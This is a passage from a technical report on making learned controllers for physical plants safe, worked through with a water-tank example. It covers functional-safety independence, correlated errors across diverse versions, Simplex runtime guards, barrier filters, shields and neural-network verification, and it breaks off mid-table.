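Engineers cannot rely on an opaque component to detect that its assumptions have failed, so the interface has to check them as well. Comparing two level sensors is easy, but checking demand is harder because sensor error can hide part of a fall in the level. If a burst main drains the tank at 0.4 metres a minute, it may take about four minutes of readings from one sensor to establish that the rate is above 0.2 metres a minute, and by then the level will have fallen 1.6 metres.

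Zheng and colleagues note that such a contract is not a formal guarantee. It also allows poor control, since a network could satisfy every line of the table and still let the tank fall to 2.9 metres each evening.

### What the standards require

Functional-safety standards let a control system stay outside their scope only if it is isolated from the safety system. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard behind the tank's SIL calculations, requires an ordinary control system not built to the standard to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. If safety software shares a computer with less critical software, IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, requires all of it to meet the highest SIL among them unless the designers show independence in both memory and time.

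Rushby explains a similar practice in aviation. Without partitioning, a fault in the less critical program could disable the more critical one, so both need the same scrutiny. If a learned controller shares an unpartitioned computer with a SIL 2 function, the controller must also meet SIL 2, which is very hard to show because it is opaque. Once engineers have shown that the two are independent, the controller needs no SIL for its ordinary control work.

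Independence also matters for the arithmetic. The estimate of one overflow in 5,000 years came from multiplying 0.088 dangerous control failures a year by a protection system that fails on 0.0023 of demands. Suppose that one control failure in a hundred comes from a power fault that also disables the protection:

overflows per year = 0.088 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0023) = 0.0011

That is one overflow in about 925 years. When just 1% of control failures have a cause that also disables the float switch, overflows are more than five times as frequent, and a better float switch would barely help.

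### Where isolation fails

Shared sensors are a source of common-cause failure. If the network, the level rule and the overflow protection all read one gauge, a gauge stuck at 6 metres defeats all three. Using different models on the same data does not help, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues for groups of AI models that vote on decisions.

Loss of power is harder to handle because the tank has two hazards, overfilling and running empty. Engineers can wire the upper switch so that a loss of power stops the pump, which is safe when the tank is nearly full. But the pump can't start without power when the tank is nearly empty, so the lower switch needs a backup supply for both the relay and the motor. Clocks can also cause trouble. If the controller and the interface get the time from the same server and it jumps by an hour, the interface may reject fresh messages or accept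 stale ones. Numbering requests with the interface's own counter avoids part of this problem.

The learned controller and the safety functions act on the same plant even when they run on separate computers. If the learned controller switches the pump on and off all night, the motor may overheat until thermal protection shuts it off, and the pump then won't start when the lower float switch signals it to. The interface's limit on switching is therefore a safety measure too. Rushby gives an example from aircraft, where the autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot, on a separate computer, controls pitch. Thrust and pitch affect each other, so the two systems constantly disturb each other's control, especially in turbulence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how a slippery road impairs steering and braking at the same time, so a car that cannot steer clear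 of an obstacle may not be able to stop either.

A shared assumption can be as damaging as a shared wire. The lower float switch and the level rule are based on the same assumed maximum drain rate, so neither will act in time if a burst main empties the tank faster than that.

Protection systems also face deliberate attacks. In 2017, intruders in the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety instrumented system and put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers. The safety system shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The safety system had its own hardware, but an intruder who reached it over the network could reprogram it. In a plant with a learned controller, isolation therefore has to cover the maintenance connections as well as the control signals. A float switch with no software cannot be reprogrammed,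 though someone could still tamper with its wiring.

### Redundancy by diverse design

If nobody can fully assure one learned controller, an owner might install three and let them vote. Three copies of the same network protect against the failure of one computer, but they make the same mistake when given the same input. The usual remedy is diversity, meaning separate designs for the same task. Diversity reduces risk as much as multiplying the designs' failure probabilities would suggest only if the designs fail independently.

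*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using conventional software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but used the same specification, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

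Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The result was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Versions from different universities failed together, so shared teaching cannot be the whole explanation.

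Eckhardt and Lee's model, which Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, apply to AI-written programs, shows why this happens. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. For two versions developed in the same way,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

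Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and versions never fail on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one team's hard inputs are easy for the other. In principle, such a pair could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

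Knight and Leveson claimed that diversity may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and later work supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and different agents and programming languages often shared the same mistake. Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that the majority shares.

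Neural networks appear to have the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.6. If each of two networks is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation of their errors, then

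P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, both networks are wrong on 0.6% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The second network is right on only about 40% of the inputs the first gets wrong, compared with 99% under independence. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently, though still not enough to get the full benefit of independence.

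These were small image tasks, and evidence from closed-loop controllers would be more useful. But studies of other kinds of model have also found correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found positively correlated errors between all the models they trained to predict Californian house prices, including neural networks and simple linear regression. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation among more accurate models, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem.

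Diverse programs are easier to use when the system has a safe response to disagreement, because it doesn't have to determine which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between their results turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. But an error that both programs make can't be detected by comparison or corrected by voting, as Nagao and Machida (2026) point out for neural networks in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*.

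For the tank, a second network trained on the same demand records would probably mispredict demand on the same unusual days as the first. A float switch is a better backup because it works on a different physical principle, has no training data and does not need to predict demand.

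## Guards that override the learned controller during operation

A float switch protects the tank whichever controller is running, but it acts only near the limits, and frequent trips make the water supply unreliable. Engineers therefore often add a guard that acts earlier and a backup controller that keeps the plant running afterwards. In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller runs the plant while its commands pass the guard's check. When a command fails, the guard switches to the backup controller, then switches back once the danger is over. For the tank, the backup could be a rule that starts the pump when the reading falls below 4 metres and stops it above 7 metres.

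### Upgrading a factory without stopping it

Simplex began as a way to replace control software in a running factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product by changing the processing sequence on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

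Voting among redundant computers did not solve the problem of upgrading control software. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it, even if the upgrade is better. If they upgrade two, the new version wins the vote, bugs included. Sha and colleagues therefore stopped comparing outputs. Under Simplex, a new program may issue quite different commands from the old one as long as the plant stays within stated limits. If it doesn't, a trusted program takes over. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program, adding any bugs they liked, and their changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

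In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a deposition process used to make semiconductors. Sha restated the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) interprets it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

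The guard needs no information about how the new program works, so engineers could later replace that program with a neural network. Zheng and colleagues still use Simplex as the run-time layer in their 2026 proposal for machines that contain large general-purpose models.

### Recoverable states and the switching rule

The guard has to act while the backup controller can still keep the plant safe. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the backup can take over and keep the plant safe from then on. A state can be safe without being recoverable. For example, if a tank is at 9.5 metres with the pump at full flow and nobody drawing water, it has not overflowed yet, but it will even if the backup takes over, because the pump needs two minutes to stop.

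The switching rule follows from this definition:

switch to the backup unless every state that the plant could reach before the next decision is still recoverable

Damare and colleagues use a slightly looser version, in which the states between decisions need only be safe, while the states at the next decision must be recoverable. Their guarantee requires the plant to start in a recoverable state. If the guard accepts a command, the plant stays safe until the next decision and is then in a recoverable state again. If the guard rejects the command, the backup takes over from a recoverable state, from which it can by definition keep the plant safe. The same reasoning applies at each decision, so the plant never becomes unsafe. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so the result holds for any network, including one that an attacker has altered.

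The tank's state is its water level and whether the pump is running. The level is recoverable up to 9 metres with the pump running and down to 2.4 metres with it off, which are the points where the float switches have to trip. Each command from the learned controller stays in force for another minute, so the guard may accept "run" up to 8.5 metres and "stop" down to 2.6 metres. With an allowance for sensor error, these limits become the readings of 8.3 and 2.8 metres from the hazard analysis. By the argument above, enforcing them once a minute is enough.

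Suppose the network gets stuck on "run" one night when nobody is drawing water. The reading is 7.9 metres and the true level is 8.1. A minute later the reading is 8.4, so the guard switches the pump to the backup, which commands "stop". The pump may deliver water for two more minutes, so the level could peak at 9.6 metres. Without any protection, the tank would have overflowed just under four minutes after the first reading.

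The rising water also passes the upper float switch at 9 metres, so the last layer of protection trips even though the guard has worked as intended. To keep the switch from tripping when the guard works, the owner has to set the guard's upper limit at 9 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 7.3 metres. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this kind of mismatch and advise engineers to design all the layers of protection together so that differences between them don't cause needless interruptions.

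### Filters that change a command as little as possible

If the pump has variable speed, replacing a full-flow command with "stop" may be a much larger correction than necessary. A filter instead searches for the safe command closest to the one the learned controller proposed.

Engineers define the safe commands with a barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In continuous time, the condition on a command is

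dh/dt ≥ −α · h, with α > 0

The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

so h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value in each step and never becomes negative. At every decision the filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

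minimise (u − u_learned)² over all commands u that satisfy the barrier condition and that the actuator can carry out

When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the continuous-time problem has a single minimum that a computer finds quickly. For other plants, the search is harder, and it is hard to bound how long it can take (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

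Take a variable-speed pump that responds at once, one-minute steps and h = 10 − L, where L is the level. If the level rises by r in the next minute, the condition becomes

10 − (L + r) ≥ (1 − γ) · (10 − L), so r ≤ γ · (10 − L)

With γ = 0.25, the permitted rise at 6 metres is 1 metre a minute, twice what the pump can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. The limit equals the pump's full flow at 8 metres, then tightens to 0.25 metres a minute at 9 metres and 0.1 at 9.6. If the network calls for full flow all night, the level rises from 8 metres to 8.5, 8.88 and 9.16 over three minutes, and it keeps closing a quarter of the remaining gap to 10 metres each minute without reaching it. With γ = 1, the pump could run at full flow up to 9.5 metres but would then have to slow down abruptly.

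This derivation does not work for the tank's real pump, which responds to commands after a delay. At 9 metres and full flow, the water reaches 10 metres before any new command takes effect. Engineers can fix the derivation by replacing L with the level predicted for when the new command takes effect, so the filter needs a correct model of the delay.

The lower limit requires its own barrier function, L − 2, and the two can conflict. Consumers may lower the level by anything from 0 to 0.2 metres a minute, and the filter has no measurement of demand. The pump's contribution p must therefore satisfy

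0.2 − γ · (L − 2) ≤ p ≤ γ · (10 − L)

With γ = 0.02 and the tank half-full at 6 metres, p must be at least 0.12 and at most 0.08, so no command satisfies both limits. A valid command exists at every level only if γ is at least 0.2/8, or 0.025. An overly cautious setting can leave the filter with no valid command even at the safest level.

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines what it would take to certify such a filter on a neural flight controller under the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections it analyses, it finds two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the prescribed methods. One requires an evaluation of the software for hazardous events, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function. The paper proposes basing the argument on the filter instead. The evidence it lists includes reviewed safety constraints,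 plant models compared with more detailed simulations, limits on outside disturbances, known delays, and proof that all the barrier conditions can hold at once. Almost all of this evidence concerns the plant rather than the network. The argument covers only the hazards that the constraints express, as Rowanhill and colleagues note, so a filter on the water level doesn't prevent a motor from overheating.

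### Shields built from rules about sequences

Some rules concern sequences of commands. For example, the interface to the tank's pump allows only one change between "run" and "stop" in five minutes, to protect the motor. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The tank has two:

always (the level is between 2 and 10 metres)

always (if the command changes, it then stays the same for five minutes)

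A shield is a guard that a program generates from rules like these. The program describes the plant as a finite set of states. On the tank, a state could consist of the level in steps of 10 centimetres, the current command and the number of minutes since it last changed. The program marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which every available command could lead to a marked state at some level of demand, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are recoverable, and in each of them the shield permits only commands that cannot lead to a marked state.

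The result is stricter than a check on the level alone. Once the pump has started, it has to run for five minutes and then needs up to two more to stop. A pump that has stopped has to stay off for five minutes and needs two more to start. So

highest reading at which the pump may be started = 10 − 0.2 − 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 6.3 m

lowest reading at which the pump may be stopped = 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 × (5 + 2) = 3.6 m

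A pump that has already run for five minutes may continue until the level reaches 8.3 metres. In the interface described earlier, the level rule overrode the five-minute rule when the two clashed, which caused an extra motor start. The shield blocks the earlier command that would have led to the clash.

The main obstacle is the number of states. The single tank has about 800 (80 levels, two commands and five values of the timer), but a network of ten linked tanks has 800¹⁰, or about 10²⁹. Engineers can merge similar states to reduce this number, though a coarser model makes the shield more restrictive.

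### Checking a plan instead of the backup controller

In ordinary Simplex, engineers must show before operation that the backup controller works. Jäger and colleagues describe black-box variants that instead check complete command sequences during operation and fall back on a stored safe sequence if time runs out.

Suppose the tank's reading is 8.2 metres and the network proposes "run". The backup program adds a continuation, "then stop and stay off". A checker calculates the highest level this plan could produce, 8.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 9.9 metres, and accepts it. The guard sends "run" to the pump and stores the rest of the plan. A minute later the reading is 8.7 metres and the network proposes "run" again. Any plan that starts with "run" could now reach 10.4 metres, so the checker rejects it and the guard carries out the stored "stop". Each stored plan must end in a state the plant can hold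 indefinitely, here a stopped pump with the lower float switch ready to restart it.

The backup program can itself be a neural network, because the guard checks each of its plans and uses the previous plan if the new one fails. Engineers then have to trust only the checker, its plant model, and the hardware. However, the computer has to predict the plant's behaviour at every decision, and Jäger and colleagues caution that small embedded computers may not do this in time.

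### A neural controller on a microgrid

The recoverable states of a tank follow from simple arithmetic, but in a power network, voltages and currents affect each other, so engineers need another way to find those states. Yang, Islam and colleagues used barrier certificates, which are functions h that prove a particular backup controller keeps the plant safe when starting from any state where h is positive. At each decision, their guard computed all the states the plant could reach in the next period, which takes a lot of processing. The next section explains this technique.

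Damare and colleagues replaced that computation with a short formula. If η is the time to the next decision, and h′ and h″ are the first and second rates of change of h under the proposed command, then

predicted h = h + η · h′ + (η²/2) · h″ + …

The guard switches if the predicted h minus λ is zero or less, where λ is an upper bound on the error from cutting the series short. The bound holds only within a fixed range of voltages and currents, so the guard also switches if the plant might leave that range before the next decision.

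They tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small network of power sources and loads that can run with or without the main grid. The learned controller set the output voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which converts their direct current to alternating current. It was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units, trained by reinforcement learning on a million simulated steps, with a large penalty for any command that would trigger the guard. The backup was a droop controller, a rule that grid engineers have long used. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the guard made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds.

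Over 100 runs in each set-up, the learned controller settled the voltage faster than the backup:

| Set-up | Learned controller | Backup controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connected to the main grid, solar only | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms |
| Separate from the grid, solar and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms |
| Separate from the grid, solar, diesel and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms |

It also kept the voltage about four times closer to its target. The guard never intervened in these runs, so it did not reduce performance.

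Damare and colleagues tested how early the guard switches by connecting a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The guard switched after 127.4 decisions on average, at 492.1 volts. Without the guard, the voltage passed the limit of 494.4 volts after 130.2 decisions. The guard therefore switched about three decisions before a violation, close to the latest possible moment. This is good for performance but leaves less than 10 milliseconds to spare.

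They then used an attack algorithm to search for states in which the network would issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, it found 8 in the first set-up, 6 in the second and 5 in the third. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the guard in place. The guard returned control after an average of 7 to 19 decisions, depending on the set-up and how cautious the return rule was. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because 100 ordinary runs had not revealed the problem. However, the proof assumes the guard's own measurements are correct, so it doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies those too.

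The proof also assumes that its equations describe the microgrid exactly, with no noise. The researchers compared these equations with the more detailed simulator they used for the tests, and the voltages differed by at most 0.21%. A physical microgrid may still differ from both models.

### When the plant differs from the model

Jäger and colleagues tested their guard on a physical robot as well as in simulation. The robot followed a path, as a parcel-delivery robot on a pavement would, and had to stay within 1 metre of it. The backup was a conventional path-following rule. Before operation, they calculated, for each range of path curvature, the set of positions and headings from which the backup could return the robot to the path. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. During operation, the guard combined only the sets for the curvatures ahead. To imitate a faulty learned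 controller, they used a conventional controller with its steering reversed.

The first tests used the same equations as the proofs. The guard looked a single decision ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and over 4,000 simulated runs the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. The next tests used a simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot on circular tracks:

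| How far ahead the guard looked | Largest deviation, simulator with slip | Largest deviation, real robot | Violations and interventions, real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 violations, 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 violations, 58 interventions |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 violations, 129 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | None, 70 interventions |

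The real robot ended up more than 11 metres off the path with the setting that the theory had shown to be sufficient. The proof was correct but assumed wheels that never slip and motors that respond instantly. A longer lookahead compensated for the difference, and Jäger and colleagues found the necessary distance by trial. The guarantee on the real robot therefore depends on testing, and a run of 70 interventions without a violation is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per intervention. They propose including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the calculations, which would allow the margin to be derived from theory again.

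The guard was also tested on a neural network that had learned to steer by imitating a human operator. Over three runs of an urban test track, with a 0.6-second lookahead, the guard intervened about once per run for roughly a second, and the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres. Three runs is very little evidence, though the guard evidently had to intervene much less than it had with the reversed steering.

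The tank has the same weakness. If a burst main drains it at 0.4 metres a minute instead of 0.2, the lowest safe reading for a stopped pump rises from 2.8 metres to 2 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.4 metres. Between 2.8 and 3.4 metres, the guard still accepts "stop" in states that are no longer recoverable. Each extra minute of looking ahead would raise the lower limit by 0.2 metres and reduce the upper one by 0.5. Covering this one fault would therefore take three extra minutes and lower the upper limit by 1.5 metres.

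Sometimes nobody can write equations that cover the dangerous situations. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of guard for this reason. For an inverted pendulum, whose physics is well known, the researchers calculated the region from which the backup could restore balance. For a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they set limits on speed and on the distance to nearby obstacles. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the learned component in both cases. Limits like the rover's are easier to set, but there is no proof that the backup can recover from every state inside them.

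### Late and repeated switching

The switching rule allows for only one decision period. If the tank's guard misses a single decision at a reading of 8.3 metres, the level can reach 10.5, so designers have to include the longest possible delay in the limits. In the 1995 version of Simplex, three computers monitored each other, and Sha and colleagues proved that they would replace a misbehaving one within twice the longest sampling period. With one-minute sampling, that delay would reduce the tank's upper limit to 10 − 0.2 − 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 7.8 metres.

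Measured delays are weaker evidence than a proven bound. Over 81,749 decisions on the robot, Jäger and colleagues' guard took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Both were well within the 50 milliseconds available, but the worst case was almost 150 times the average, and the researchers say they still need to explain the gap.

Neural networks add delays because the software and graphics processors that run them are designed for good average speed. On the microgrid, a round trip to the computer running the neural network took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the decision period, so every command arrived one decision late. This should have affected performance more than safety, since the guard checked each command against the plant's current state. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network in one isolated part of a chip and the sensing, the guard and the backup in another. If the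 neural network misses a deadline, the guard can switch to the backup, as it would for a bad command.

Repeated switching between controllers can cause problems even when every switch is correct. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make the plant unstable. Each controller may damp an oscillation when it runs alone, but switching at the wrong points in the cycle can make the oscillation grow. Filters have a similar problem near the edge of the safe region, where small fluctuations repeatedly turn the correction on and off, which wears out the actuators.

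The usual remedy is to delay returning control to the learned controller. Damare and colleagues return it only when the guard is unlikely to intervene again for a chosen number of decisions. For four decisions on the tank, this means waiting until the level reads 8.3 − 4 × 0.5 = 6.3 metres. The water takes ten minutes to fall that far from 8.3 metres at the heaviest demand, but on a quiet night it may take until morning, and the backup runs the tank the whole time. The return rule on the microgrid is a heuristic, but this does not weaken the safety proof, because returning control too early only leads to another switch.

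### The cost of caution

Every margin in the guard narrows the range in which the learned controller can operate. Margins already take up 2.5 metres of the tank, and this rises to about 4 metres if the owner also wants to avoid tripping the float switches. If the network's advantage comes from filling the tank to the top at night, when electricity is cheap, the guard may remove much of the reason for using the network.

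Limits that depend on current conditions can restore some of the controller's operating range. Suppose consumers always draw at least 0.1 metres a minute during the day. The net rise is then at most 0.4 metres a minute, and the upper limit becomes 10 − 0.2 − 0.4 × 3 = 8.6 metres instead of 8.3. The assumption has to hold for the whole recovery, so the guard must not use the daytime limit in the last three minutes of the day. The robot's guard works the same way, except that its limit depends on the curvature of the path instead of demand.

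Jäger and colleagues also tried to let the robot stray further before the guard intervened by combining two backups, a slow one that could recover from a wider range of states and a faster one. In simulation, the guard with both backups intervened when the robot was on average 0.439 metres off the path, compared with 0.406 metres for the slow backup alone and 0.392 metres for the fast one. The gain was modest and came partly from using up a margin that the real robot needed, as all three of its violations with the half-second setting occurred with this combination.

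### Guards that depend on learned perception

All the guards so far read the plant's state from ordinary instruments, but a guard can also depend on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby use this difference to define two classes of system. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no machine learning to perceive the plant or choose an action, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception. Even if its logic is correct, it may be checking commands against a wrong estimate of the plant's state.

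A drone that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace belongs to the first class, because conventional navigation can measure its position and conventional guidance can turn it back at the boundary. A self-driving car usually belongs to the second class, because only learned perception can currently tell where the pedestrians are. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software could not have predicted the collision either.

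The strength of the whole system therefore depends on what the guard uses to see:

| Arrangement | Assurance of the whole system |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional guard with conventional sensing | Strong, for the hazards that the guard covers |
| Conventional guard that relies on the learned controller's own perception | None |
| The same, with two different learned perception systems feeding one picture of the world | Weak |
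| Either of the last two, plus a conventional guard with conventional sensing | Strong, and the conventional guard has to act less often |

In the last arrangement, engineers can benefit from a guard that they cannot assure, because the safety claim depends on the simpler guard behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several conventional guards for different circumstances, with an assured detector that selects among them. In a car, one guard could use radar and emergency braking in slow traffic, and on the motorway another could combine speed control with cameras that don't use machine learning.

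Systems with assured guards are much easier to build in a water works or a substation than on a road because ordinary instruments can detect the hazards. The exceptions are hazards that operators detect with a trained model, such as one that estimates water quality from indirect measurements or finds leaks in camera images. A guard that acts on such a model's output is only as reliable as the model, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs can reveal some of the model's errors but not all.

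Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the physical system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle bus with its own closed track does not need to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, designers of an industrial plant can install a conventional gauge to measure a quantity that the guard would otherwise have to infer from a model, usually at much lower cost than building a new track.

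## Mathematical proof about the network and the system it controls

A guard stops bad commands from reaching the plant, but the owner still wants to know whether the network will issue any. Sometimes engineers can settle this before operation by mathematical proof. Nobody needs to understand the network's weights for this, because a program can use them to calculate limits on what the network can produce. The statements that such a program proves have this form:

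for every input in region X, the output lies in the permitted set Y

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on an annual contest between these programs. One set of test problems, from Collins Aerospace, involves networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. It covers three kinds of property, each of which has a counterpart in the town's water tank. Robustness would mean that a sensor error of 0.2 metres changes the pump command only slightly. Monotonicity would mean that a lower water level never leads to a lower pump speed. An if-then property could be that the command is always "stop" when the reading is above 8.3 metres. If engineers can prove the 8.3-metre rule for the network itself, the guard will never have to enforce it.

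### Bounds that hold for every input

Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, and e is the number of metres by which the level falls short of its set point. A network with two hidden units sets the pump speed u, where 1 is full speed:

u = ReLU(e) − ReLU(e − 1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The pump therefore runs faster as the shortfall grows to 1 metre, and at full speed beyond that. Engineers want to prove that u stays between 0 and 1 for every e from 0 to 2. Testing a thousand values of e would leave the values between them unchecked.

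Bound propagation passes ranges, instead of single numbers, through the network layer by layer. The simplest version uses plain intervals. ReLU(e) lies between 0 and 2. Since e − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(e − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on u is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound, meaning that it always contains the true output, but it is too wide to prove the property. The lower bound is too low because it combines ReLU(e) at e = 0 with ReLU(e − 1) at e = 2, and e cannot have both values at once.

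Splitting the range at e = 1 and keeping e as a symbol gives the exact answer:

for e from 0 to 1: u = e − 0 = e, which lies between 0 and 1

for e from 1 to 2: u = e − (e − 1) = 1

The true range is therefore 0 to 1. Splitting without the symbols would not have found it, because plain intervals still give 0 to 2 for the upper half.

A program can also keep the symbols without splitting, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1,

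a · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, for any slope a from 0 to 1

With z = e − 1, the upper line gives u ≥ e − e/2, which is never negative. The lower line gives u ≤ e − a · (e − 1), whose maximum is 2 − a, at e = 2. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, and a slope of 1 gives the exact bound of 1. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. But in a large network, the gaps between the lines usually add up from layer to layer, and no choice of slopes removes them all.

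### Exact search and branch-and-bound

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. With every unit fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can determine whether any input violates the property. Exact methods search through the combinations of on and off units.

An SMT solver (for satisfiability modulo theories) starts from the opposite of the property. Here it looks for an e between 0 and 2 that makes u greater than 1 or less than 0. If no such e exists, the property holds. Mixed-integer programming turns the search into an optimisation problem. For a unit with output y and an input z between l and h, where l is negative and h positive, it adds a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

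y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h · d, y ≤ z − l · (1 − d)

Setting d to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z. The solver then searches for the largest u over all values of e and all switch settings.

The small tank network described at the start of this report has 128 hidden units, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations. Most of them cannot occur for any real input, but a program has to rule them out. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

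Branch-and-bound avoids most of the combinations. The program first computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. It also checks individual inputs for counterexamples. If neither step succeeds, it splits the problem and repeats both steps on each part, where the bounds are tighter. It can split the range of an input, as in the example at e = 1, or treat a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. PyRAT, a French tool, splits inputs on small networks and units on larger ones. For ReLU networks, such a search can always reach an answer given enough time. If it reaches the time limit first, the result is "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the property.

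### From collision avoidance to power grids

This field became known through the networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and applied it to ACAS. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) describes Reluplex as an extension of the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm unrelated to the Simplex architecture for guards. Reluplex added variables for each unit's active and inactive outputs and explored assignments that satisfied all the constraints.

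The benchmark has 186 queries about 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three programs each answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample gives engineers an exact input at which the network violates the property.

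The 2026 competition was much broader. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen programs and 3,618 queries on 553 networks, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. The 2025 results show how much the difficulty varies with the task:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Queries answered by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
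| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
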